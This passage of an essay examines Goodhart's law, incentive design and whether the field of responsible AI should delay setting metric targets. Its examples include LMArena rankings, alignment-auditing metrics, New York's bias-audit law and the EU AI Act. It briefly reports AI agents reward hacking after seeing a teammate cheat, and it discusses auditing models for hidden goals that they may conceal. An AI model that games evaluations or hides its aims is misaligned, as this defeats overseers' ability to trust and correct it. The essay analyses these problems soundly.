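Goodhart's law can still undermine a measure that passes all these checks. Goodhart originally observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when someone uses it for control. *Goodhart's Law*, by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, attributes the popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," to Marilyn Strathern in 1997. The popular version is too strong. The logging company's target for truck weights worked well, probably because the weight of a load is almost exactly what the company cared about. The danger is greater when a measure tracks its construct less closely.

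*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a measure can stop tracking its goal, and a bank that wants applicants to understand its refusals could run into all of them.

Choosing the highest score also selects for luck. If the bank tries 20 letters and keeps the one with the best survey result, that letter probably benefited from a lucky sample and will score lower next time. This happens with any imperfect measure, even if everyone is honest.

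A pattern may also hold only within a certain range. Among the bank's existing letters, shorter ones may be easier to understand. If the bank then sets a target for brevity, it may end up with letters too short to explain anything.

The bank can also raise the score without improving applicants' understanding. It might print the exact answer to the survey question in bold at the top of the letter. Applicants could then repeat "high debt-to-income ratio" without knowing what it means or what to do about it.

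Finally, people with goals of their own may manipulate the measure, like a branch manager who leaves complainants out of the survey to earn a bonus. The social scientist Donald Campbell warned that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

Only the last of these requires bad faith. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) note in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* that researchers can game a metric unintentionally while trying to beat the best published result. Each team keeps the methods that raise the score, so over the years the field's methods come to suit the test.

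### The work that nobody measures

A target can also do harm when its measure stays accurate, because it can draw effort away from people's other work. The economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employer pays a worker a fixed wage plus a bonus that depends on measured results. A larger bonus encourages effort, but because the results depend partly on luck, it also exposes the worker to more risk, which the worker dislikes.

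With a single task, the best bonus depends on how reliable the measure is. Suppose effort t is worth t to the employer and costs the worker t²/2, and the bonus rate is α. The worker will choose t = α. Let r stand for the worker's dislike of risk and σ² for the variance due to luck. The combined gain to employer and worker is then α − α²/2 − rσ²α²/2, which is highest when

α = 1/(1 + rσ²)

If the measure is perfectly reliable, σ² is zero and the worker should receive the full value of any extra effort. If rσ² is 4, the best rate is a fifth of that. The reward should therefore be weaker when the measure is unreliable, even if the worker has no other tasks.

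Holmstrom and Milgrom then gave the worker several tasks that compete for attention, so a reward for one draws effort away from the others. The harder it is to measure the other tasks, the weaker the reward for the measurable one should be, and sometimes a fixed wage is best. Their example is paying teachers by their students' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not cover.

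An invented example shows how large the loss can be. Suppose a team at the bank has ten hours a week to improve how it explains refusals. It can spend them on the letters, which the survey measures, or on talking to applicants who are still confused, which isn't measured. Both kinds of work are necessary, so let the value of the week's work be the square root of the hours on letters multiplied by the hours on conversations. If the team spends five hours on each, the value is √25, or 5. Suppose the team then gets a bonus for the survey result and spends nine hours on letters and one on conversations. The hours on letters rise by 80%, but the value falls to √9, or 3.

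The bonus might also make the team work longer, as the experiments on goals suggest, but with the same nine-to-one split it would need almost 17 hours a week to get back to a value of 5. The result depends on the formula. If conversations added little for applicants, moving hours to the letters would be an improvement. The example also assumes that the team would divide its time sensibly without a bonus, but a team that has been ignoring the problem may not.

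### A leaderboard in 2025

In April 2025 Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model and advertised a rating that put it second on LMArena. The rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, as the announcement briefly mentioned. The publicly downloadable version later ranked 32nd. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the release.

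Testing many variants can inflate a rating even if none is better than the others. If 27 equally good models receive ratings with random errors, the highest rating will on average be about two standard errors too high. Tuning for conversation may have added a larger distortion, because visitors vote for the answers they like, and a friendly, confident style can win votes without making answers more accurate. LMArena's managers responded that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model, and they changed the site's rules.

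This case concerned helpfulness and reputation, not an ethical principle, and no regulator or contract required a particular rank. A company whose product launch depended on a safety score would have a stronger motive. AI agents also do a growing share of development work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) found that among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

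### Keeping a target useful

Michael Schrage, a research fellow at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, is among those who think critics exaggerate these problems. In the initiative's *Michael Schrage Defends Metrics-based Leadership* (2019), he argues that organisations harm themselves and their customers by valuing metrics too little. He says many critics have an outdated idea of what a metric can be, and that companies can now measure performance in real time and revise their measures as they learn. He also points out that the alternative is often a manager's personal judgement, which may be worse.

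His last point is a fair challenge to anyone who would abandon measurement, but his evidence for the rest is weaker. He lists successful companies, such as Amazon and Netflix, that rely heavily on metrics, but does not consider how many unsuccessful companies did the same. The companies he lists can also observe sales and subscriptions directly, whereas a company that wants to respect autonomy has nothing comparable to count. Still, several of the faults described above have practical remedies.

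One option is to use several measures. If the bank's team also had to do well on a measure of its conversations with applicants, spending nine hours on letters would no longer be worthwhile. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest that testing with a diverse range of benchmarks might reduce the effect of each benchmark's biases. The measures need to test different things. On AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks, Meta's small Llama 3.1 model had the best safety score of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared. On R-Judge, it recognised only 4% of the safe records as safe, the worst result of any model. Reporting either score alone would give a false impression.

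An apparent relation between two measures can also be due to chance. When Wang and colleagues had tested seven models, these two results had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A company that had relaxed one target because it seemed to conflict with the other would have done so unnecessarily.

Keeping test questions private makes it harder to train a model to pass them. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers keep some questions private, and the team behind MASK withheld 500 of its 1,500 examples to check for such training. A gap between public and private results is a useful warning that a model may have been trained on the public questions. On GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, models did significantly worse when researchers gave them new questions of the same kind, which suggests that the public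 questions had leaked into training data. The bank could similarly change its survey questions each quarter. But secrecy would not have prevented the Llama 4 episode, because LMArena's visitors write new questions all the time, and Meta could tune its model to what voters like without knowing what they would ask.

Outside audits deal with faults the developer has no reason to look for. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that several of the field's most-cited benchmarks needed substantial correction after independent researchers re-examined them. It treats these corrections as a sign that the field is maturing. If an auditor chose which of the bank's applicants to survey, a branch manager could not leave out the dissatisfied ones. The bank could still print the answer at the top of the letter, unless the auditor also interviewed some applicants to find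 out what they understood.

If nobody can measure the neglected work, the better choice in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model is a weaker reward for the work that can be measured. The bank could discuss the survey result in performance reviews without tying pay to it, and accept that some people will make less effort. Another option in the model is to divide the jobs. One group would do the work that is easy to measure, such as encrypting customer records, and have strong incentives to meet its targets. Another would do the work that is hard to measure, such as helping confused applicants, for a fixed salary. This removes the temptation to neglect one task for the other, but it only works if the tasks can be separated. The same designer has to make a form both quick to complete and respectful of the applicant, so those tasks can't be split between two groups.

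## The argument that an immature field should wait

Using several measures or hiring an outside auditor helps a company that already knows what it wants to measure. People who argue for waiting doubt that responsible AI has reached that point. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The first measures in a field rest on concepts that people have not yet settled.
2. Once a number exists, people direct their effort towards it and come to treat it as fixed.
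3. Correcting the number later is costly.
4. A field should therefore set targets only after its concepts and practices have matured.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion depends on two further assumptions: that waiting does less harm than having to correct a bad target, and that the field can mature without targets. Most replies to the argument concern these assumptions.

### Numbers before understanding

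The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued in 1961 that fruitful measurement usually requires a lot of qualitative work first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, he argued that scientists usually accept a theory long before they have quantitative methods for testing it. They then judge a new method partly by whether its results agree with the theory. One of his examples is Dalton's law, which says that elements combine in whole-number proportions. The law conflicted with some of the best measurements of the time, and chemists who assumed it was correct later improved their techniques. In *Kuhn and Measurement*, Fisher summarises Kuhn's point as that scientists often cannot get numbers that fit a theory until they know which numbers to expect.

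If chemists had had to drop any theory that disagreed with the best available measurements, they would have dropped Dalton's. This is a good reason not to attach heavy consequences to early measurements, but a weaker reason not to make them. The chemists had to make poor measurements before they could make good ones, and Kuhn thought that increasingly precise measurements eventually expose the anomalies that lead to new theories. He was also writing about the laws of physical science, whereas a bank that surveys its refused applicants needs to know only whether one letter works better than another.

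Psychology may have started measuring too early. The psychologist Joel Michell separates two tasks in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997). The scientific task is to find out whether an attribute is a quantity, meaning that its levels add up the way lengths do. The instrumental task is to build procedures for measuring it. He accuses psychologists of skipping the scientific task. They can count the correct answers on an intelligence test, but the count does not show that the ability behind the answers is a quantity.

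Michell blames a definition that the psychologist S. S. Stevens published in 1946, which says that measurement is the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to a rule. Anyone who accepts it can measure an attribute by inventing a rule, without ever asking whether the attribute is a quantity. In one European university's psychology library, Michell found 44 books that defined measurement. Of these, 39 followed Stevens's pattern, and none gave a definition resembling the one used in physics. In *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (2000), Michell calls this a pathology of science, because psychologists accepted a hypothesis without seriously testing it and then disguised that failure.

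Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, uses depression to explain how an attribute could have an order but no quantity. Suppose Ann is more depressed than Ben, and Ben is more depressed than Carl. If Ben is more prone to anxiety than Carl, and Ann is more prone to suicidal thoughts than Ben, there may be no fact about which difference in depression is larger. Transparency could be similar. A bank that starts giving a standard reason for refusals, and later gives each applicant a personal one, has improved twice, but the improvements may not be comparable.

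Other psychologists think Michell overstates his case. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh, whose reply is reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, point out that researchers do test indirectly whether an ability is a quantity. They assume that it is, build a statistical model that predicts how people will answer test questions, and check the predictions. Larroulet Philippi concludes that Michell gives optimists no decisive reason to give up, but that they still have to show that such attributes are quantities.

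Like Ohnesorge's objection, this one counts mainly against averages and composite scores in AI, not against pass marks. Michell's warning about definitions applies more widely. If a company defines fairness as whatever its fairness test measures, it will never discover that the test is wrong.

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues make a related point about AI research in their 2026 position paper, *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*. Researchers used to ask whether machines can behave intelligently, and now they also ask whether machines can do so while being safe, interpretable and aligned with human values. Whether a photograph contains a bird is a matter of fact, and the rules of Go are fixed before the game starts, but people have to work out through discussion what counts as "aligned". Decades of experience gave researchers some confidence that higher scores on capability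 tests meant real progress, but Lotfi and colleagues argue that nobody has established this for tests of alignment or safety.

The contrast is overstated for some properties. Checking whether a chatbot reveals a customer's home address is about as easy as checking whether a photograph contains a bird, even if people disagree about privacy in general. Lotfi and colleagues themselves exempt energy efficiency. The premise that early measures rest on unsettled concepts is therefore true of dignity and alignment, partly true of privacy and fairness, and mostly false of energy use.

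### How the thermometer improved

The physicist Lord Kelvin held the opposite view to Kuhn's. A social science building at the University of Chicago bears a paraphrase of his words: "When you cannot measure, your knowledge is meager and unsatisfactory." The University of Chicago Magazine's *Laboratory Balance* explains that the 1929 building was meant to resemble a laboratory. The best evidence for Kelvin's view is that people built useful thermometers long before they understood temperature.

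*Inventing Temperature*, NYU lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of the same name, lists the reference points that early thermometer makers used. Around 1600 Sanctorius chose snow and a candle flame. Later choices included the greatest heat of summer, melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, and the hottest water in which a person could hold a hand still. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman kept his own standard, without reference to anyone else's.

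These makers started from the sensation of hot and cold. The first instruments, thermoscopes, used the expansion of a fluid to show whether one thing was hotter than another, without giving a number. People trusted thermoscopes because the readings mostly agreed with sensation, and could then use them to correct sensation. If someone moves one hand from hot water and the other from cold water into the same lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope shows that the lukewarm water is the same temperature throughout. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which each stage of knowledge builds on the one before and may correct it.

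Numerical thermometers needed fixed points, and boiling water turned out to be a poor one. Its temperature depends on air pressure, so a Royal Society committee formed in 1776 recommended a standard pressure. The Swiss scientist Jean-André De Luc had found that water also gets more than a degree hotter between the first bubbles and a full boil. He then spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, and the purified water did not boil until 112.2°C.

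Henry Cavendish's solution was to put the thermometer in the steam above the water. This worked well, and scientists relied on the steam point as a standard for about a century before anyone could explain why it was steady. In the early 1880s John Aitken found that steam can cool below its usual condensing temperature without turning into water if the air contains no dust. Ordinary air contains enough dust to keep the steam point steady.

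Scientists also had to choose between air, mercury and alcohol for their thermometers, which expand at different rates. De Luc tested them by mixing hot and cold water. On a scale with 80 degrees between melting ice and boiling water, an equal mixture of water at those two temperatures should read 40, and NYU gives the mercury reading as 38.6. The test was valid only if the same amount of heat always warms water by the same number of degrees, which nobody could check without a trustworthy thermometer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scientists escaped this kind of circle by refining their idea of what temperature was and their way of measuring it together, because they could not settle either one first.

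This history refutes the claim that a field must settle its concepts before it measures anything, but it does not show that measuring will always settle them. Historians remember the thermometer because it succeeded. Michell points out that although temperature turned out to be a quantity, other attributes that come in degrees may not be. The process also took almost three centuries.

Responsible AI also differs from temperature in that developers may change their behavior to get a better reading. For most of this period, thermometer makers were free to use whatever standard they liked. If a government in 1640 had fined anyone whose thermometer did not use the greatest heat of summer as a reference point, makers would have had less reason to look for something better. The case supports measuring early, but it also supports leaving people free to replace their measures.

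### Ideas that benchmarks can sideline

The experiments on goals and the history of benchmarks give good evidence that people direct their effort towards a number. Lotfi and colleagues focus on work that does not improve the number. They borrow the term "exaptation" from biology, where it refers to a trait that evolved for one purpose and later became important for another. Some bones in the mammalian middle ear, for instance, were once part of the jaw. Research ideas can also find unexpected uses, but only if somebody keeps working on them. Lotfi and colleagues argue that fewer such ideas survive when researchers judge almost all work by benchmark scores.

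Their main examples come from AI's own history:

- In the late 1990s and early 2000s, a method called the support vector machine did better than neural networks on the benchmarks of the time, and most researchers moved to it. Neural networks later became the basis of modern AI.
- The long short-term memory network, a neural network for sequences such as speech, appeared in 1997. It attracted few citations for about a decade before companies used it in voice assistants.
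- Researchers tried neural networks for translation in the 1990s, but statistical systems dominated until about 2014.
- The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which two networks compete and one learns to produce realistic images, did not claim better results than existing methods. One reviewer thought it might not be strong enough for the conference. It became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

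A new method is at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years tuning the established ones and building software and hardware for them. Someone with a new idea has to recreate much of this work before the idea looks competitive.

However, every idea on the list survived, and the conference accepted the 2014 paper. The examples show delay at most, and benchmarks may not have caused it. Neural translation needed faster computers and more data before it worked well, as Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge, so the earlier scores may have accurately reflected what was useful then. Lotfi and colleagues also concede that nobody could name an idea that had disappeared completely. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will prove essential. That is a reason to keep some variety in research, but it doesn't show how much.

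Lotfi and colleagues also cite a study by Klinger and others, which found that the range of topics in AI research had stopped growing. This is more direct evidence of narrowing, although Lotfi and colleagues accept that the cost of computing and the influence of industry contributed to it.

The evidence that numbers become fixed is mixed. Researchers replace benchmarks quickly once the best models score near the maximum, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index changed most of its questions in 2025. But Stevens's definition of measurement still dominated psychology books more than four decades after he published it. A general definition may last much longer than any test based on it, which makes it more important to get the definition right.

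Lotfi and colleagues would keep benchmarks, but they object to letting one kind of measure decide which research survives before anyone has shown that it tracks the real goal. They suggest that conferences score papers under several systems, such as one that rewards new ideas and another that rewards performance, and accept the best papers from each. They would also protect exploratory work for a limited time and then check what came of it.

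### A progress measure for alignment auditing

AI researchers Sam Marks and Richard Ngo had this disagreement over a specific measure in 2025. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) proposes a way to track progress in alignment auditing, which means examining AI models for hidden goals and other behaviour their developers did not intend. Ngo objected in the comments.

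Marks's proposal builds on experiments by his colleagues at Anthropic. Researchers train a model to have a known fault, such as a hidden goal, and let an AI agent investigate the model. They run the investigation many times with different tools and record how often the agent finds the fault. A tool counts as progress if the agent succeeds more often with it. In the first experiments, the most useful tools were one that searched the model's training data and several that examined its internal workings.

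Marks wants such a measure because alignment researchers often cannot tell whether their work is succeeding. Newcomers do not know what to work on, and a few prominent people largely decide what is important. A team may learn whether its project was good only from the response to its paper. Researchers who design model architectures or make models run faster do not have this problem, because they agree on which numbers should improve.

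Ngo replied that great science comes from new concepts, which nobody can compare numerically with the old ones. Before Darwin, predicting which biological problems the theory of evolution would solve would have been about as hard as thinking of the theory. If physicists after Galileo had organised their work around a number, they would not have known which number to choose and would have missed most of the later progress. Ngo thinks junior researchers should feel unsure what to work on, because the field is confusing, and should learn to judge research for themselves. This is close to giving them a learning goal instead of a performance goal.

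Marks answered that a good way to prove an insight is to solve a problem nobody else can, as nuclear physicists did in 1945 when they built a bomb far more powerful than earlier physicists would have thought possible. He also argued that Ngo's objection applies to any concrete problem that someone sets for a field in advance, whether or not it has a numerical score.

Ngo and Marks agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Ngo wrote that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics", and Marks strongly agreed. Marks said he was not asking people to invent measures in general, and that he had developed this one after long work on auditing. He listed three views Ngo might hold that they would still disagree about: that this particular measure is bad, that nobody in the field can yet design a good one, or that progress measures are always bad.

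Ngo's comments fit the second possibility best. He expects any stand-in for alignment to be a bad one because of the nature of the problem, and he does not criticise the details of the auditing measure. He and Marks therefore still disagree about whether anyone can recognise a good measure before the field has a good theory. Marks thinks people should examine his proposal on its merits, while Ngo thinks the state of the field is reason enough to distrust it.

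Ngo's historical examples are strongest for discoveries that change a field's basic concepts. Auditors also have the more ordinary job of finding faults in a model before a company releases it. A success rate can help them choose tools for that job even if it adds nothing to a deeper theory. The rate would do harm if researchers gave up on new theories that didn't raise it, and Marks invites this by describing an auditing researcher's job as building tools that raise the rate.

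Other commenters criticised the measure itself. Ryan Greenblatt worried that the test models differ too much from the AI systems that would be most dangerous. Current models are bad at concealing their aims, so an auditor can often discover those aims just by testing how the models behave, but Greenblatt does not expect this to work on the systems that concern him most. Fabien Roger expected most methods to find a given fault either almost always or almost never, so that a rise from 50% to 60% would matter little. Marks himself said that the field had only one high-quality test model for open-ended audits, which had taken 8 to 12 months of full-time work to build. Researchers could respond to all of these criticisms by building better test models, and the criticisms were possible only because Marks had described a specific measure.

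His proposal has no threshold and no penalty for a low score. Ngo is therefore objecting to any use of a number to guide research, which is a stronger position than opposing hard targets.

### What it costs to correct a number

Lotfi and colleagues say that assumptions about evaluation become ten times harder to revise once they are part of the law, but they cite no evidence for this. One case that fits is the four-fifths rule for hiring, which stayed in federal guidelines for 48 years and was withdrawn for reasons unrelated to any better measure. Companies can change their own thresholds much faster, as Anthropic's 2026 revision of its safety policy shows. Researchers can replace a benchmark within months.

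Whether waiting is sensible can depend on how long it takes to correct a bad target. Suppose a bank has a 60% chance of choosing a good target for its refusal letters now. A good target would help 500 applicants a year, and a bad one would harm 500 a year until the bank corrected it. If the bank waits three years, it will know which target is good.

Starting now with a good target helps 1,500 applicants whom waiting would not. If the target is bad and the bank drops it after one year, 500 applicants are worse off. The expected benefit of starting now is 0.6 × 1,500 − 0.4 × 500, or 700 applicants. If the bank takes longer than three years to correct a bad target, the loss grows faster, because the bad target is also in place of the good one the bank could have adopted.

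| Years needed to correct a bad target | Expected benefit of starting now, in applicants |
|---|---|
| 1 | 700 |
| 3 | 300 |
| 5 | −500 |
| 10 | −2,500 |

The two choices are equally good if correction takes three years and nine months. With these invented figures, the bank should start now if it sets the target itself, and wait if the target would be part of a law that takes a decade to change. The example also assumes that the bank learns as much by waiting as by trying. If it can learn which target is good only by using one, as the history of the thermometer suggests, it gains nothing by waiting three years.

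### What waiting costs, and when it would end

In the example, waiting means that 1,500 applicants miss the help a good target would have given them. Real delays harm people too. Auditors used a very simple measure to expose how often face-analysis services misjudged darker-skinned women. Researchers still disagree about how to define fairness, so if the auditors had waited for agreement, they would not have published yet.

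Lotfi and colleagues argue for caution about benchmarks because AI research loses only some efficiency if they are wrong, but may be discarding the ideas it most needs if they are right. This is reasonable for decisions about which research to publish or fund, but not for AI systems already in use, where an unnecessary delay leaves people exposed to harm that a crude target might have prevented. Bad targets also harm people, as they did the New York teacher with the erratic scores.

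Advocates of waiting also need a way to tell when a field is mature, or every new dispute will become a reason to wait longer. Michell offers a clear test, which is to show that an attribute is a quantity before claiming to measure it. But thermometers would have failed this test for much of the time that people used them to learn about heat. Expert agreement is no better a test for fairness, because some of the disagreement is moral and may never end.

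A more practical test would be whether separate teams, using different measures of the same property, rank AI systems in a similar order, and whether those rankings predict complaints or other harm. The test itself requires measurement. A delay could also have an end date, as it did when the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. Lotfi and colleagues propose a time limit for exploratory research, which would suit delays too, because someone would have to check at the end what the extra time had achieved.

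Companies that expect to miss a target have a reason to call the field immature. Tobacco companies spent decades asking for more research into whether smoking caused disease. But a self-interested argument can still be correct, and others have an interest in setting targets early. A company that already scores well gains from a threshold its competitors will miss, and auditors gain from selling the tests.

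Delay is a particular problem in AI because developers hold much of the evidence that the field needs to mature. A company could withhold data about its systems and then cite the lack of data as a reason to wait. Anyone who agrees to a delay should therefore ask for the data in return.

### Which steps to postpone

People who say a field should wait may mean it should postpone measuring a property, deciding which scores are acceptable, or penalising those who fall short. The argument supports some of these delays much more strongly than others.

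A field's immaturity is a weak reason to postpone measurement. Early scores deserve suspicion while concepts are unsettled, but people often settle a concept partly by trying to measure it, and a score with no consequences is fairly easy to correct. The main exception is when funding or publication starts to depend on a single measure. Even then, no one would have to stop measuring, because funders could use several measures and exempt some exploratory work.

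The case for postponing a threshold depends on the property being measured. If a regulator required every bank to score 80% on the same survey of understanding, the survey's definition of understanding would become the official one, although nobody had shown that it was the best. This is a good reason to delay a common threshold for a contested property. A bank could still set its own provisional threshold and investigate any score below it. There is no similar reason to delay thresholds for energy use or the encryption of customer records, because people already agree on what they are measuring.

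The argument for waiting is strongest for penalties. A penalty gives developers a reason to manipulate the measure, and those who have paid to comply with a rule may resist changing it. Mistakes in a penalty set by law can take years to correct. These problems are worst when the penalty depends on a contested outcome, such as a fine for scoring below 80% on fairness. They hardly arise with a fine for refusing to publish a score or publishing a false one, because a court can decide whether a developer did either without defining fairness. Where the harm is severe and irreversible, such as deaths from a faulty medical system, a crude penalty may still be better than waiting several years for a precise one.

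## Numbers in laws and technical standards

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, penalises employers for failing to publish a fairness figure but not for having a bad one. It covers automated employment decision tools, which are software that scores or selects candidates for jobs and promotions. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers may use such a tool in the city only if it has had a bias audit and they give the required notices. An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must post a summary on its website.

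The European Union's AI Act of 2024, by contrast, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and leaves the details to technical standards. When the standards were late, the EU postponed the rules. The two laws are not a controlled comparison, because one covers a single use of AI in one city and the other covers dozens of uses in 27 countries. But they are among the few real examples of governments either requiring a number early or waiting.

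### The calculation New York prescribes

The auditor compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by both together. If the tool selects people, the auditor reports an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

Many tools give each candidate a score and let the employer choose the cut-off. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This rule is easy to apply, but it can hide a gap in who gets an interview. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, but group B's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. About 54% of group A and 46% of group B score above the median, so the employer would publish an impact ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 10% of applicants,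 it invites about 117 people from group A and 83 from group B, a ratio of about 0.7.

The city set no passing value for the ratio and gave no guidance on what to do about a low one. The 0.8 threshold still mattered to employers because, under the federal four-fifths rule, a lower ratio counted as evidence of adverse impact. An employer who published a ratio of 0.7 broke no city rule, but anyone who sued could use that ratio as evidence.

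### How many employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as if they were applying for jobs. The students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about a tool. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

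These figures suggest that most employers ignored the law, but nobody outside the companies can tell whether they did. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score 40% of the weight and an interview 60% can therefore fall outside the law, while another that reverses the weights has to publish an audit of the same software. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of the tool, and applicants never see the weights.

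Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". A missing report may mean that the employer has no such tool, believes its tool is exempt, is still looking for an auditor, or is keeping its audit private. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had chosen not to use its tools for New York jobs in order to comply, so the law changed at least one company's behaviour without making its tools fairer.

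The students searched only about four months after the law took effect, and their sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates. A longer search, reported in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), had similar results. It ran until November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 separate audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. An industry report found that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, but not all of that software makes or guides decisions, so the shortfall in audits is unknown.

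### What the published ratios reveal

The two studies' results differ, probably mostly because they counted in different ways. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports they collected were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, or about 30 per report. If low ratios occurred independently at a rate of nine in 386, about half of all reports that size would contain at least one. Anyone who turned the law into a hard target would have to decide whether to judge a tool by its worst ratio or by something like an average, and the choice would change the result for many tools.

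The published ratios probably also make hiring tools look fairer than they are. In a companion study that Wright and colleagues cite, auditors said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below 0.8. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that had shown low ratios for two groups. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that employers hid bad results, but hiding them would make financial sense, because a discrimination case can cost much more than the city's maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year.

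Missing data is a bigger problem for the ratios that employers did publish. Applicants often decline to state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some of them. In several audits, more applicants had missing information than had complete information. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants have missing information, the group's true selection rate must lie between

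*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

A group's ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. When some applicants' demographic information is missing, the group's true ratio would be lowest if they all belonged to the group and the tool rejected them, and highest if they all belonged to it and the tool selected them. Suppose the tool selected 90 of a group's 200 known applicants, the highest group's rate is 50%, and 100 applicants have missing information. The published ratio is 0.9, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to about 1.27. If the missing applicants all belonged to the group and were rejected, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues examined could be below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If these applicants have the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the share falls to 28%.

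Auditors also applied the formula differently. The impact ratio cannot exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest rate, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. The city lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which often removed Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results. It also lets employers pool their data with that of other companies using the same tool, so a reader often cannot tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so that audit did not measure how the tool treats real people.

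Some of these faults, such as the median rule, were visible in the written requirements. Researchers could find others, including the ratios above 1 and the random scores, because employers had to publish their audits. That supports the view that people find errors in a measure faster by using it. The support would be stronger if the audits had also helped applicants, but there is little sign that they did. Wright and colleagues found that none of the reports explained enough for a candidate to decide whether to apply, and that the gaps in publication make it impossible to know whether the law has reduced discrimination.

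### Who checked the audits

The city relied on complaints to enforce the law, although applicants seldom know that a tool has assessed them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the first two years of enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.

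The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases. The department's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Even with a prescribed formula and published audits to check against it, the department missed most of the potential problems. A law that required officials to judge whether a tool was fair in a broader sense would have been harder to enforce.

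The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. It has since gained a new commissioner, a larger budget and a research division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders research into how such tools affect employees.

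New York's main problems were that employers could decide whether the law applied to them and that the agency checked very little. A few more years of research on fairness measures would not have fixed either problem. But more testing before 2023 might have led the city to replace the median rule with a measure of selection at the cut-off each employer uses.

### Europe's duty without a number

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if it has one of the uses on a list that includes hiring and credit scoring. The list would usually cover a bank's loan system. The developer of such a system must look for biases that could lead to discrimination, make the system appropriately accurate and robust, and state its accuracy in the instructions, but the Act sets no minimum accuracy.

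Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, are supposed to supply the technical detail. If a company follows a harmonised standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the company complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers. Companies may ignore the standard, but they must then show compliance in another way. A threshold in a harmonised standard would therefore be formally voluntary, but most companies would probably aim for it.

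The timeline below draws on the European Parliament's guide *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, and on the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation, better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI |
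| April 2025 | They miss the first deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request and extends the deadline to August |
| August 2025 | They miss the second deadline |
| 8 July 2026 | The EU adopts the Digital Omnibus |
| 2 August 2026 | Original start of the rules for listed uses, such as hiring and credit |
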